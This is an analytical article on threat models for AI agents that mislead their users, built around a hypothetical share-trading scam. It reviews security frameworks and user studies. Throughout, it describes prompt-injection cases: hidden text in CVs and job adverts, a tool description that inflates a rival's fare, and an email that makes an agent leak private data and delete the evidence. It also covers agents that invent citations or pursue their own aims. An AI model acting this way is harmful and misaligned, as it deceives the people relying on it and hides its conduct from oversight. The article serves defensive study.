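Other established methods do include people. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, lists phishing as a way into an organisation. It also lists "user execution", in which the attacker relies on a person to open a malicious link or run a malicious file. User execution fits the step where a programmer installs a malicious software package that a manipulated coding agent recommended. It doesn't fit a user buying a share, because nothing malicious runs on the user's computer. ATT&CK's entry for financial theft, which includes email fraud against companies, is closer to the takeover trade. But a catalogue of techniques doesn't show a team where in its own system a person might be misled.

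The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the scoring system that FIRST maintains, includes people in a different way. It rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, and one of the things it considers is whether anyone other than the attacker has to take part. In version 3.1, the part of the score that reflects how easily an attacker can use the flaw is

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI,

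as the *CVSS v3.1 Risk Calculator* shows. AV stands for attack vector (how remote the attacker can be), AC for attack complexity, PR for the privileges the attacker needs, and UI for user interaction. UI is 0.85 if no user has to do anything and 0.62 if a user does. Requiring a person's action therefore lowers exploitability by 27%.

A flaw could be easy to exploit over the internet without an account and completely destroy the integrity of one system's data, but have no other effect.

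No user needed: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

User needed: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

The impact part of the score is 3.60 in both cases. Adding it and rounding up to one decimal place gives 7.5 ("high" severity) if no user is needed and 6.5 ("medium") if one is. An organisation that fixes high-severity flaws first would leave the flaw that needs a user until later.

Some reduction makes sense, since an attack that needs a user's help will sometimes fail. But the 0.62 is fixed, so it doesn't reflect how often people help. It is the same for someone who receives a suspicious file from a stranger and someone who has relied on the same assistant every day for a year. If people accept an assistant's advice most of the time, the lower score could make the flaw look less urgent than it is.

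Version 4.0 replaces "required" with two values, passive and active. *User Interaction*, from CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines passive interaction as limited and involuntary, without the user getting round any protection. In active interaction, the user consciously does something specific with the system and the attacker's material, or undermines a safeguard. Version 4.0 also drops the multiplication and sorts combinations of ratings into groups that experts have ranked by severity, then works out the score from the group. A flaw that needs no user interaction still scores highest.

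The finer scale helps with some attacks on agents, because a user who merely opens a conversation in which the agent reads a poisoned page does less than one who approves a warning. But both versions rate only a person's part in compromising the system, and in the takeover trade the purchase happens after the assistant has accepted the false story. If the assistant monitors news by itself, the correct rating may be "none", although the attacker earns nothing until somebody buys. FIRST also leaves monetary losses out of the CVSS 3.1 score and suggests that organisations consider them separately.

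### Methods that put people inside the analysis

In 2007 the security researcher Carl Ellison proposed analysing "ceremonies". A network protocol is a set of rules for the messages that computers exchange. A ceremony extends the protocol to include the people using the computers, and treats each person as a node that sends and receives messages. Even a protocol that protects a connection perfectly can fail in use if someone misreads the screen. Researchers have since applied the idea to electronic voting, where the security of the result can depend on voters carrying out certain checks.

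When the takeover trade is drawn as a ceremony, it has an obvious weak point. The user receives a claim that nobody has authenticated, then sends the broker an authenticated order that they can't easily take back. An analyst who saw those two messages side by side would want to know what the user checks in between. The human node is hard to describe realistically because people don't follow rules as reliably as computers do, and a person in a hurry may skip the step that makes the ceremony secure.

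Cranor's 2008 framework says more about how people fail. Cranor distinguishes attacks that "fool the software" from attacks that "fool the humans", and points out that simple tricks often fool people. The framework has four steps:

1. List every point where security depends on something a person does.
2. Automate those tasks where software would do them better.
3. Work out how people might fail at the remaining tasks.
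4. Find ways to make those failures less likely, and repeat the process if too many remain.

The third step includes a checklist for judging whether people notice a security message, understand it, believe it, have a reason to act on it and are able to do so. In the takeover trade, the user gets no security message at all, and Cranor regards a missing message as at least partly responsible for a failure like this. If the assistant did show a warning, the user would have to weigh it against a profit that disappears in an hour, and Cranor notes that people tend to ignore security messages when they care more about avoiding delay. Showing a warning with every recommendation could cause the same fatigue as repeated permission requests.

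The second step, taking people out of the process where possible, needs care when the software is an AI agent. Cranor recommends it because automated components are generally more accurate and predictable. Letting the portfolio assistant trade by itself would remove the user's mistake, but false news can also mislead an agent into a bad trade. It would be better to automate the check for an official announcement with a simple program, because a persuasive story can't change how the program works.

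Cranor designed the framework mainly to explain the behaviour of well-meaning users, and suggests that traditional threat modelling may be better at finding what attackers can exploit. The paper also leaves for later work the question of whether the framework is useful to security engineers. The framework is therefore better used alongside STRIDE than as a replacement. An analyst can use STRIDE to find how false news reaches the assistant, and Cranor's framework to find why the user might believe it.

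Some conventional threat models include human behaviour, but STRIDE-per-element does not, and neither do agent threat models like that of Gao and colleagues, which count only what the agent does. ATT&CK lists several ways of exploiting people, and CVSS has a rating for their involvement, but neither covers a person who takes a harmful decision on a manipulated agent's advice. Ellison and Cranor had included people in the analysis by 2008, well before language-model agents existed. OWASP argues that methods such as STRIDE must be expanded or mapped to AI vulnerabilities. The expansion needed to cover the user's decision could be small. Beside each person in the diagram, a team could write down what false advice might lead them to do and what would stop them.

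## Two newer threat lists that include the misled user

In 2025, two groups published threat lists for AI agents that cover the misled user. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) presented ATFAA in April. Narajala and Narayan work in security at Amazon Web Services but wrote the paper independently of their jobs. In December, OWASP published a catalogue of 17 threats and a shorter Top 10. A team using one of these lists will find the misled user among the entries, rather than having to think of the threat itself as it would with STRIDE-per-element.

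Both lists include this threat, but they are weaker evidence of its importance than two independent lists would be, because Narajala and Narayan drew on OWASP's threat model when they compiled theirs. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) explains that OWASP had been publishing guides to agent security since February 2025.

### ATFAA and its threat T7

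Narajala and Narayan started with security research from 2023 to 2025. They recorded the threats, affected components and defences in each source, and prioritised threats that agents create or make much worse and that standard frameworks don't handle well. They also looked at past failures, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose behaviour quickly degraded in 2016 after hostile messages from users. Seven security researchers and AI practitioners reviewed the draft. The final list has nine threats in five groups.

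Narajala and Narayan did not test the threats extensively against live systems, and they call for others to do so. ATFAA is therefore organised expert opinion. A team can use it to decide what to check for in its own product, since that doesn't require knowing how common each threat is. It is a weaker basis for deciding which threats matter most, which is the purpose of the paper's ratings.

T7 is "human-agent trust manipulation". Attackers exploit people's tendency to trust AI to get them to perform unauthorised actions, reveal sensitive information or override security controls. They do this by adding "trust amplification signals" to the agent's output. Narajala and Narayan's four examples are false certainty, false authority, imitation of a trusted style, and pressure to act immediately. In the takeover trade, the assistant could call the bid certain, cite a regulatory filing that doesn't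 exist and tell the user to buy within the hour. It wouldn't need to imitate a trusted style, because the user's own assistant already writes in one.

Read strictly, this definition leaves out the takeover trade, because the user was entitled to buy the shares and no security control blocked the purchase. The explanation that follows is broader and refers to "harmful actions", which would include the purchase. A team that uses ATFAA should work from the broader wording.

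The paper rates each threat on three scales.

| Measure | Levels that the paper defines | Rating for T7 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Low, medium, high | Very high |
| Impact | Medium, severe, critical | Severe |
| Difficulty of detection | Low, medium, high, extreme | Extreme |

"Very high" is not on the paper's likelihood scale, and no other threat in the list has that rating. It may be a slip, since the paper also gives another threat, T1, a detection rating of "severe", which belongs to the impact scale. "High" already covers attacks that exploit common weaknesses and need little access or knowledge, so it's unclear what "very high" adds. The paper also offers little evidence for the rating. None of its 21 references is a study of how people respond to automated advice, although aviation researchers had published such studies decades earlier.

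The "extreme" rating for detection is easier to defend. It describes attacks that look like normal operation unless somebody carries out a specialised investigation, as the takeover trade does in the broker's log. The impact scale suits private investors less well because it measures harm to an organisation, so a user's loss of $3,750 would hardly register. Narajala and Narayan also link T7 to healthcare, where bad advice could harm patients, but link financial fraud to two other threats. A team building a portfolio assistant could easily conclude that T7 doesn't apply to its product.

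T7 has no worked example, nor do the other four threats in the second half of the list. The example for T1, which covers attacks on the agent's reasoning, is close to one. An attacker plants contradictory financial criteria in the documents that an agent processes, and the agent approves transactions that break the rules while giving reasons that look consistent. If the agent instead recommended those transactions to a manager, who approved them because the reasons looked consistent, this would be an example of T7.

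Narajala and Narayan also match each threat to a STRIDE class and classify T7 as spoofing. This fits false authority and imitated styles, but the recommendation in the takeover trade comes from the real assistant. The classification points the team towards authentication, STRIDE's remedy for spoofing. A badge confirming that the message came from the real assistant would be accurate, but it might make the user more likely to buy.

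### Decentralised oversight

SHIELD, the set of defences that accompanies ATFAA, has six strategies. Narajala and Narayan assign only one of them to T7, decentralised oversight, in which several independent people or systems share monitoring and approval. The other five separate the agent's components, watch its behaviour, check for tampering, limit its permissions or protect its logs.

Its most concrete measure is to require more than one approval for a critical action. How much this helps depends on whether the approvers judge independently:

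P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts | first has accepted).

In the takeover trade, 100 users received the false advice and 20 of them bought. Suppose each purchase had needed approval from a second person, who also accepted the advice one time in five. If the two judged independently, only four of the 20 purchases would go ahead, and the attacker's gain would fall from $75,000 to $15,000. But the second person would probably see the same recommendation from the same assistant, along with a colleague's approval. If that raised their acceptance rate to 60%, 12 purchases would go ahead and the attacker would make $45,000. If the second person approved whatever the first had approved, all 20 would go ahead and the extra step would add no protection.

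The second approver therefore needs information the assistant did not supply, such as the companies' own announcements. The measure also suits a company's finance department better than a private investor, who usually has nobody to ask.

Decentralised oversight includes five other measures:

- Separate AI agents audit the working agent. An auditor that reads the same false story may believe it too, so it also needs its own sources.
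- People from different departments, such as security and compliance, monitor the agent together.
- Explanation tools make the agent's decisions easier for reviewers to follow.
- The amount of review rises and falls with the risk of the task.
- Outsiders carry out periodic audits and simulated attacks.

Narajala and Narayan also assign decentralised oversight to T8, in which an attacker floods reviewers with trivial alerts so that they miss the important one. The two uses can conflict, because each extra approval protects against a single misled person but adds work for the reviewers the attacker is trying to exhaust. Matching the amount of review to the risk should reduce the conflict, as long as the attacker can't make a dangerous request look routine. The paper discusses the drawbacks of four SHIELD strategies, including the friction that frequent permission checks cause, but not those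 of decentralised oversight.

### OWASP's human manipulation threat

OWASP's longer list, *Agentic AI*, numbers its threats differently from ATFAA and lists the misled user as T15, human manipulation. OWASP reasons that people become less sceptical of an agent they deal with directly, and that an attacker who compromises the agent can use this to make them take harmful actions. Its examples include processing a fraudulent payment, clicking a phishing link and spreading misinformation. The user may have permission to do all of these, so T15 covers the takeover trade more clearly than ATFAA's definition does.

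A team can also find T15 by answering the six questions OWASP uses to group the threats, such as whether the team's agent relies on stored memory and whether it uses tools. The fifth question is whether the AI needs human engagement to achieve its goals or work effectively, which is close to the question missing from STRIDE-per-element. For a portfolio assistant whose user places the trades, the answer is clearly yes, and this leads the team to two threats, human manipulation (T15) and the overloading of human reviewers.

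Unlike ATFAA's T7, T15 comes with two scenarios. In one, an attacker hides instructions in material that will be read by a company's copilot, an assistant with access to the user's emails and files. The copilot then gives the user the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's, and the user trusts the answer and wires the money. In the other, a compromised assistant tells the user to click a link to install a security update. The link leads to a phishing site, and the attacker takes over the user's account.

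OWASP recommends four main defences, and they work much better against the link than against the false bank details.

Limiting the agent's ability to print links would stop the phishing scenario as OWASP describes it, but the agent could still give the user an attacker's bank account number or recommend buying a share. The limit would also make it harder for users to check the agent's sources. A provider could reduce that problem by allowing links only to approved sites.

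**Restricting the agent's tools** gives an attacker fewer ways to reach it. But the hidden instructions may well arrive by email, and a copilot that can't read email is not much use for handling invoices.

**Monitoring whether the agent keeps to its role** would catch a copilot that started deleting files, but it would not flag one looking up a supplier's bank details, because that is part of the copilot's job.

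**Filtering manipulated responses**, with a moderation tool or a second model, could catch crude pressure or a suspicious web address. A false account number looks like a real one, so the filter would have to check it against a record that the attacker could not have changed.

OWASP also organises its defences into six playbooks, and the fifth covers both human threats. Much of it deals with overload, advising teams to limit notifications, share reviews among staff and automate low-risk approvals so that people have time for decisions with serious consequences. This should also help against manipulation, because reviewers with fewer requests can check each one more carefully.

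The part of the playbook about identifying manipulation is weaker. Its two measures are checking that the agent's goals stay consistent and counting how often the agent tries to change them. Neither covers what the user read or did. In the takeover trade, the assistant's goal is to find good investments for its user, and that goal doesn't change when a false story misleads it. A more suitable measure, flagging responses that "influence human decision-making in unintended ways", appears in the first playbook, which OWASP does not list as covering human manipulation. That measure does address the effect on the user's decisions, but it would be difficult to automate because recommendations are meant to influence decisions.

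One measure in the fifth playbook is to monitor reviewers' behaviour directly. OWASP recommends recording when they override the AI, and flagging decisions that they first refuse and later approve in suspicious circumstances. For example, a manager might reject a payment in the morning and approve it an hour later, after the agent has supplied a new explanation. The change of mind may be reasonable, but the flag gives an investigator a specific decision to check.

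OWASP applies its list to three example systems: a workplace copilot, a set of smart security cameras and a program that handles expense claims. Human manipulation (T15) appears only in the copilot example. In the camera example, a malicious agent poses as the home's security assistant and sends false "all clear" signals. OWASP classes this as identity spoofing, but a homeowner who relied on the signal would also be a misled user. Teams should therefore consider T15 for any system whose output people act on, not only chat assistants.

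### The entry in OWASP's Top 10

OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners with developing its shorter list, the Top 10. In that list, the threat is ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines ASI09 as the abuse of "user trust and authority bias" to obtain unsafe approvals or sensitive information. Authority bias is the tendency to give too much weight to the opinion of someone who appears to be an expert.

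Velida suggests in *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents* that an agent can appear to be an expert when it is wrong because a language model uses the same measured tone for a figure it has calculated and for one it has invented because a tool failed. Velida, a software developer, built Biotrackr, an agent that answers questions about its owner's sleep, weight, food and activity. It might report that the owner has gained 1.3 kg in three months and add that a less active February probably caused it. The weight gain comes from the records and the cause is a guess, but the wording doesn't distinguish between them.

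PointGuard AI gives three examples of ASI09 attacks: "helpful-assistant Trojans", invoice fraud through a copilot, and "weaponized explainability". The invoice fraud resembles OWASP's bank-details scenario. Weaponised explainability presumably refers to the problem Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe, in which "confident, polished explanations" lead people to approve harmful actions. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks in the Top 10 are "not theoretical" and name a real incident for six of the ten entries, but not for ASI09.

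Velida quotes all nine of OWASP's recommended defences. The table shows whether each defence acts on the agent, the interface (what the user sees or has to click) or the person, and what it might do in the takeover trade.

| Defence | What it involves | Acts on | Likely effect on the takeover trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmations | Several approval steps before the agent opens very sensitive data or does something risky | Interface | Little, unless the broker also adds a step before the user's own order |
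| Immutable logs | Tamper-proof records of what users asked and what the agent did | Agent | None at the time, but an investigator could trace the false story |
| Behavioural detection | Monitoring for exposed data and risky actions over time | Agent | Little, because the assistant only reads news and gives advice |
| Reporting | A plain-language summary of the risks and a way to flag suspicious behaviour, which can trigger a review or a temporary lockdown | Interface and person | An early report could protect users who haven't bought yet |
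| Adaptive trust calibration | More oversight for riskier tasks, labels such as "unverified source", and staff training | Agent, interface and person | A label could prompt the user to look for an official announcement |
| Content provenance | Source, time and an integrity code for every recommendation, and a block on actions without a trusted source | Agent and interface | The user could see that the story came from an unfamiliar website |
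| Separating preview from effect | No changes to outside systems while the user previews an action | Agent and interface | None, because the user intends to place the order |
| Interface safeguards | Red borders on risky advice, reminders about manipulation, neutral language and staff training | Interface and person | A less excited message and a visible warning might slow the user down |
| Plan-divergence detection | An alert when the agent departs from its approved sequence of steps | Agent | None, because the assistant follows its usual steps |

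Several of these defences protect against an agent that acts without proper approval, and an agent that only gives advice can satisfy them without becoming any safer for its user. Biotrackr's 12 tools, for example, can retrieve data but not change it, and Velida counts this towards both explicit confirmations and the separation of preview from effect. But read-only tools don't prevent the harm that opens Velida's article, in which the owner skips a doctor's appointment because the agent has invented a 23% improvement in their sleep. The portfolio assistant in the takeover trade is also read-only.

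The same limit applies to "least agency", a principle that OWASP introduced with the Top 10. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains that developers should give an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, well-defined tasks. That is good advice for an agent with access to a bank account, but an assistant that can only read the news and write messages has almost no autonomy left to remove.

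Provenance is more useful, but it doesn't establish that the original text is true. An integrity code changes if anyone alters the text after the agent has read it. In the takeover trade nobody does, so the code would match, the source and time would be correct, and the record would show that the assistant had accurately passed on a lie. OWASP's requirement that the source be trusted could help. Velida's suggestions for Biotrackr focus on recording which tool supplied each figure, which works well when all the data comes from the owner's own devices. A portfolio assistant reads the open web, so somebody also has to decide which websites it may rely on for news of a takeover.

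Plan-divergence detection has a similar weakness. For Biotrackr, a question about yesterday's steps should lead to one request for activity data. Velida says that if the agent gives health figures without requesting any data, the answer is almost certainly invented, and that a simple question that triggers eight or more requests might indicate an attack. These are good signs of an error or a hijacked agent, but they would miss the takeover story, because the assistant normally reads news pages and recommends trades.

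The interface defences act closest to the user's decision. Velida gives Biotrackr a permanent banner stating that it does not provide medical advice. The banner is part of the program's fixed code, so neither the model nor an attacker who controls only what the agent reads can remove or reword it. Velida also tells the model to report that the owner averaged 11,200 steps, above a target of 10,000, without congratulating them, because praise could make the owner trust the model more. Both measures take little effort to add, but the neutral style is less secure because it depends on the model following its instructions.

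Reporting works too slowly to save the first victims of a fast attack. The users in the takeover trade have no reason to complain until the price falls. Reporting could still help against an attacker who wanted to repeat the trick the following week. Biotrackr has no reporting button yet, and Velida finds something missing under all nine headings, from tamper-proof storage to alerts for unusual behaviour. These gaps are unsurprising in a side project with one user, but they suggest that a small developer will have to choose among the nine. The Top 10 entry would be more useful to such a developer if it included evidence about which ones work.

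### How MAESTRO divides the same threat

MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method that the Cloud Security Alliance published in February 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers: the underlying model, its data, the agent framework, the infrastructure, the tools for evaluating and observing the system, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem in which agents meet users and other agents. A team using it doesn't start from a list of threats, but looks for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross between layers.

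The takeover trade crosses several layers. The false story enters through the data layer, the model and the framework turn it into a recommendation, and the recommendation reaches the user in the ecosystem layer. By tracing this path, the team would see that a problem with its data can end in a loss for its customer, which it could miss if it examined each component alone. But the layers describe technology and its surroundings. The user's decision comes after the last layer, so the team still has to add that step itself.

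OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE, but chose not to build its own list on it because it was concerned that a formal method might put newcomers off. MAESTRO also covers many traditional threats that OWASP deals with elsewhere. The two are easy to combine, and a team could use MAESTRO's layers to trace how false information travels through the system and OWASP's T15 as a reminder to consider the person who receives it.

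### Attackers, misaligned agents and honest mistakes

A user can receive the same bad recommendation because an attacker planted it, the agent is pursuing its own aim, or the model made a mistake. The three entries do not all cover the same causes.

| | ATFAA T7 | OWASP T15 | OWASP ASI09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who misleads the user | An attacker, through the agent | An attacker, through the agent | An attacker or a misaligned agent |
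| Does an agent with its own aims count? | No | No, OWASP lists it as a separate threat | Yes |
| What the user does | Acts without authorisation, reveals information or overrides a control | Takes a harmful action, such as making a fraudulent payment | Gives an unsafe approval or reveals information |
| Main defences | Several approvers and separate audits | Limits on the agent and filters on its answers | Confirmations, warnings, source labels, logs and monitoring |

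The entry about misaligned agents under ASI09 relies on Aikido's summary, which describes the threat as coming from attackers or misaligned agents. OWASP's longer list is less consistent about the attacker's role than the table implies. It defines T7, misaligned and deceptive behaviour, as arising "without direct malicious input", but in its copilot example for T7, an attacker's hidden instructions make the copilot send out private data while giving the user a normal summary of their email. Elsewhere in the document, OWASP describes human manipulation as something agents do by exploiting people's trust, without mentioning an attacker.

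This overlap matters because not every defence works against every cause. A label reading "unverified source" is useful whether an attacker wrote the false story or the model invented it, and so is a second approver with independent information. But defences that keep hostile text away from the agent work only against an attacker. If the agent itself favours a particular company's shares, its sources may contain no hostile text, and a team that treats every misleading recommendation as prompt injection would be looking for the problem in the wrong place.

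For Biotrackr, Velida considers unintentional over-trust a bigger risk than manipulation. That is probably right for a private health tool with one user and few outside sources. It is less likely to be right for a portfolio assistant, because the assistant reads websites that anyone can write for and other people can profit from its mistakes.

### Whether explanations help

The lists differ on explanations. Narajala and Narayan recommend explanation techniques as part of their answer to T7, and OWASP's fifth playbook recommends AI-assisted summaries to help reviewers decide faster and with better information. The defences for ASI09 instead include a plain-language summary of the risks that is "not model-generated", because, as Velida puts it, a model might rationalise its own errors.

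ASI09's argument is the stronger one when the agent may be compromised. An attacker who controls the recommendation may also control the reasons given for it, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone can make an explanation more convincing. A manipulated summary can speed up a reviewer's decision without improving it. If the assistant is compromised, a paragraph in which it argues for the takeover is part of the attack. But a list of the pages it read is still worth having, provided a separate program takes the list from the logs and the agent can't edit it. The list would show the reviewer that the whole recommendation rests on one unfamiliar website.

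### How much evidence the lists rest on

All three entries predate what Li and colleagues describe as the first large-scale study of how people respond to compromised agents. That study also tested several kinds of warning, so the lists' recommendations about labels, banners and red borders were informed guesses at the time. Research on cockpit automation and security warnings partly supported the general idea, but it couldn't show which label would work on an agent's advice.

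None of the entries includes a direct measurement of how often a product's own users follow bad advice, but ATFAA's independent audits could provide one. Auditors already test whether simulated attacks on an agent succeed, and they could also test whether people then follow the agent's advice. With the participants' consent and pretend money, they could plant a false takeover story, let the assistant recommend the share, and count how many people buy it. They could then repeat the test with the "unverified source" label added.

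## An experiment with 303 people and compromised agents

In February 2026, Li and colleagues published an experiment much like the share-trading one, but with everyday and professional tasks. The 303 participants did these tasks with compromised agents, then answered questions about whether anything had seemed wrong. Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning, so the results are also relevant to the labels and banners that the OWASP Top 10 recommended without evidence.

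### How the experiment worked

The experiment ran on HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a website that imitates software that people use at work. Each participant gets a role, a goal and an agent to help with it, along with realistic material such as a working email inbox or a complete software project. The website plants an attack in each task and records what the participant clicks and what the agent does. Participants start each task with a fresh copy of the agent.

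The experiment has nine tasks, grouped by what the user has to trust. Li and colleagues call the groups perception (what the agent reads from outside), memory (what it has stored) and action (what it does with its tools).

| Group | Task | What goes wrong | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Write cover letters | White text in a job advertisement | Spells "University" as "Universität" |
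| Perception | Choose a job applicant | A hidden layer in one CV | Overrates that applicant |
| Perception | Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire | Reports a dangerously high score |
| Perception | Assess an applicant's code | A misleading comment in the code | Misjudges its quality and security |
| Perception | Answer a question from the web | A planted page at the top of the search results | Switches off its search tool and invents citations |
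| Memory | Find a software package | A false guide in the agent's knowledge base | Recommends a malicious package |
| Memory | Book an appointment and a flight | The agent mixes up the two tasks | Mentions the user's heart surgery in the flight booking |
| Memory | Answer emails | A malicious email | Sends out private data and deletes the evidence |
| Action | Choose transport | A false instruction in a tool's description | Inflates a competitor's price |

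In the appointment task, nobody attacks the agent, and the leak is accidental. The agent does the harm itself in that task and in the email task. In the other seven tasks, it gives the user something false to act on.

Doing all nine tasks would have taken more than two hours, so each person did three, which took about 40 minutes. Li and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and offered €9 an hour. They started with 329 people and removed 26 who had finished too quickly, ignored the instructions or given poor answers. Of the remaining 303, 70% were under 35, 89% had a degree, 39% worked in IT, and 87% used language models frequently or every day. The results may therefore not apply to older or less experienced users.

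After each task, participants answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's work. The perception rate is the share of cases in which they answered "yes" or "unsure". The accurate identification rate is the share in which they also described the attack correctly.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks worked in 98.9% of test runs. They also worked more than 93% of the time on five other models, all now old. Some newer agents resist far better, as the finance tests on Claude Opus 4.6 showed, but not all do. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports average compromise rates above 90% on two interfaces for web agents. GPT-4o's age matters less for the results about people, because nearly every participant received the manipulated output they were meant to judge.

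### Hiring an applicant and booking a ride

In the hiring task, the participant plays a project manager who must choose the most qualified applicant and can open the CVs as PDF files. One CV contains invisible text that credits the applicant with a superior education and extensive experience in mathematics, which is a priority in the job description. The agent reads this text and ranks the applicant too highly. The participant could discover the problem by opening the CV and looking for the mathematics experience, but the agent was supposed to save them from having to read the CVs.

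In the transport task, the agent compares two companies, QuickRide and MetroHail. The attacker has added a sentence to the description of QuickRide's tool, telling the agent to add $10 to MetroHail's fare. Suppose QuickRide costs $28 and MetroHail costs $22. The agent shows fares of $28 and $32 and recommends QuickRide, and the user pays $6 too much. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, so the user could catch the attack only by finding MetroHail's fare somewhere else. That may be impossible, because the company was invented for the experiment.

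In both tasks, as in the takeover trade, the person makes the final decision. But Li and colleagues report whether people noticed something, not whom they hired or which ride they chose.

### How many attacks people noticed

One group saw a notice about risks once, at the start. Another saw a small icon and warning beside every answer. In the third group, a dialog box appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, and the participant had to acknowledge it before continuing.

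| Warning | People | Tasks | Tasks in which they noticed something | Perception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 183 | 549 | 47 | 8.6% |
| Constant reminder | 60 | 180 | 36 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 180 | 45 | 25.0% |

Accurate identification rose from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert. Only 24% of people noticed the one-time notice, so its results are probably close to those with no warning. Other research also gives little support to general notices. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how readily people took its diagnostic advice.

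The perception rates are shares of tasks, not of people. Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. That is still low, but it is much higher than the 8.6% of participants who, according to the paper's opening, perceive the attacks.

Li and colleagues give group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 in their description of the method, but 183, 60 and 60 in their results. Only the second set fits the published percentages. With 103 people doing three tasks each, no whole number of cases comes to the reported 20.0%. The first set would also give an overall average of about 18%, while the published average is 14.1%.

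The discrepancy matters because random assignment with equal chances would almost never put three times as many people in one group as in another. If the researchers ran some groups later, or assigned people in some other way, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

The gap between the notice and the other two warnings is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the reminder and the alert could be. If the reminder and the alert worked equally well, groups this small would still differ by five percentage points or more about a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues rank the alert clearly above the reminder, but their data don't support so clear a ranking.

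### What the perception rate leaves out

Every participant faced an attack or a leak in every task. The experiment had no comparison group whose agents worked properly, so it is impossible to tell how many of the "yes" and "unsure" answers were false alarms. Suppose people whose agents worked properly would have reported something odd in 5% of tasks after the notice and in 15% after alerts that interrupted them. The alerts would then have raised genuine detection from about 4% to 10% of tasks, instead of from 8.6% to 25%.

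The identification rate is better evidence that the alert helped, because few people would correctly describe a hidden attack by chance. However, an alert about a particular answer tells people where to look.

A study that did include honest answers suggests that people find it hard to tell them from misleading ones. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave more than 200 people recommendations from an AI, some of them wrong and accompanied by explanations designed to persuade. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations almost as much as the correct ones, and trusted the wrong ones most when the explanation sounded like an expert's, with a neutral tone and authoritative evidence.

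The alert has another problem. Li and colleagues do not explain how their software decided which output was suspicious. Because they had planted the attacks themselves, they could have made it right every time. A real product would have to find the attack first. If its detector caught 60% of attacks, and people noticed the rest as rarely as they did with the notice, the perception rate would be

0.6 × 25.0% + 0.4 × 8.6% = 18.4%.

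A reliable detector would also make the alert less necessary, since the product could withhold the manipulated answer. Alerts are most useful when detection is uncertain, but then some will interrupt people over answers that haven't been manipulated.

Even with a perfect detector, most people would be deceived. Suppose 1,000 users each receive one manipulated answer, and everyone who notices a problem refuses to act on the answer.

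Deceived with the notice = 1,000 − 86 = 914

Deceived with the alert = 1,000 − 250 = 750

Fall = (914 − 750) ÷ 914 = 18%

The alert nearly triples the perception rate, but the ratio is that high only because so few people noticed anything without it. In the takeover trade, an 18% fall would cut the twenty purchases to about sixteen and leave the attacker with roughly $60,000 of the $75,000.

The assumption that people refuse exactly when they perceive a problem is also doubtful. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, measured noticing and acting separately. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with an assistant that tried to manipulate them at ten points. At one point it praised a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price than the alternative. For some participants, a separate model monitored the conversation. When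 it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked, and the participant then saw a short prompt to reconsider, which they could dismiss.

People with no warning followed the assistant's steering 71.7% of the time, while those with the dismissable warning did so 53.7% of the time. Half of the unwarned group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the warned group. Yet 80% of all participants never used a button for flagging manipulative messages, and the warned group did not use it reliably more than the others. A warning can evidently change what people do without making them report a problem, so the perception rate may understate how much warnings protect people. The rate could also overstate that protection, because people may notice manipulation and go along with it anyway.

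A real detector triggered the cartoon dog's barks, so the result is more useful to designers than one from a perfect alert would be. Over the assistant's 28 messages, the dog barked on average about four times when the script contained no manipulation, and missed about one of the ten planned manipulations. The warning reduced compliance despite these errors.

### Six ways of missing an attack

Li and colleagues used participants' comments to identify six thinking patterns that lead people to miss attacks:

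- **Task-focused tunnelling:** people concentrate on finishing the job and have no attention left for security.
- **Partial verification:** they check the agent's first few answers and trust the rest.
- **Utility override:** they know about a risk but accept it because the agent is so useful.
- **Transparency preference:** they take a security warning as a sign that the system is well made.
- **Algorithmic adherence:** they assume that an agent that performs well is also safe, and hand their judgement over to it.
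- **Vigilance degradation:** after enough good experiences, they stop checking.

These patterns are plausible, and partial verification and vigilance degradation are closely related to automation bias. The evidence for them is mostly quotations, such as a student's remark about checking only "the first few things". Li and colleagues also describe an escalation in which an agent's usefulness leads people to check less, then to trust more, and finally to stop judging for themselves. Establishing that sequence would require following the same people for longer than the 40 minutes this experiment lasted.

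The design may also have encouraged tunnelling. The opening tutorial told participants to adopt a natural, task-oriented mindset, so that they wouldn't suspect a security test. They were paid to complete tasks and lost nothing if they hired the wrong applicant. Real employees under deadline pressure may behave similarly, but someone about to spend $10,000 of their own money has more reason to check.

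Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of those attacks. Li and colleagues call this the awareness-action gap. But the rating is weak evidence that participants knew the task was risky while they worked and failed to act on it. In the example questionnaire, the severity question comes after the task and begins by revealing the attack, so the rating shows how serious people thought the attack was once they knew about it.

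The people who noticed attacks had what Li and colleagues call a security mindset, a habit of questioning what the agent does. They had started with lower trust in AI, 3.68 out of 5 compared with 3.96 for the others. In a separate analysis, however, the perception rate was nearly the same for people with low initial trust (8.2%) and the rest (8.3%).

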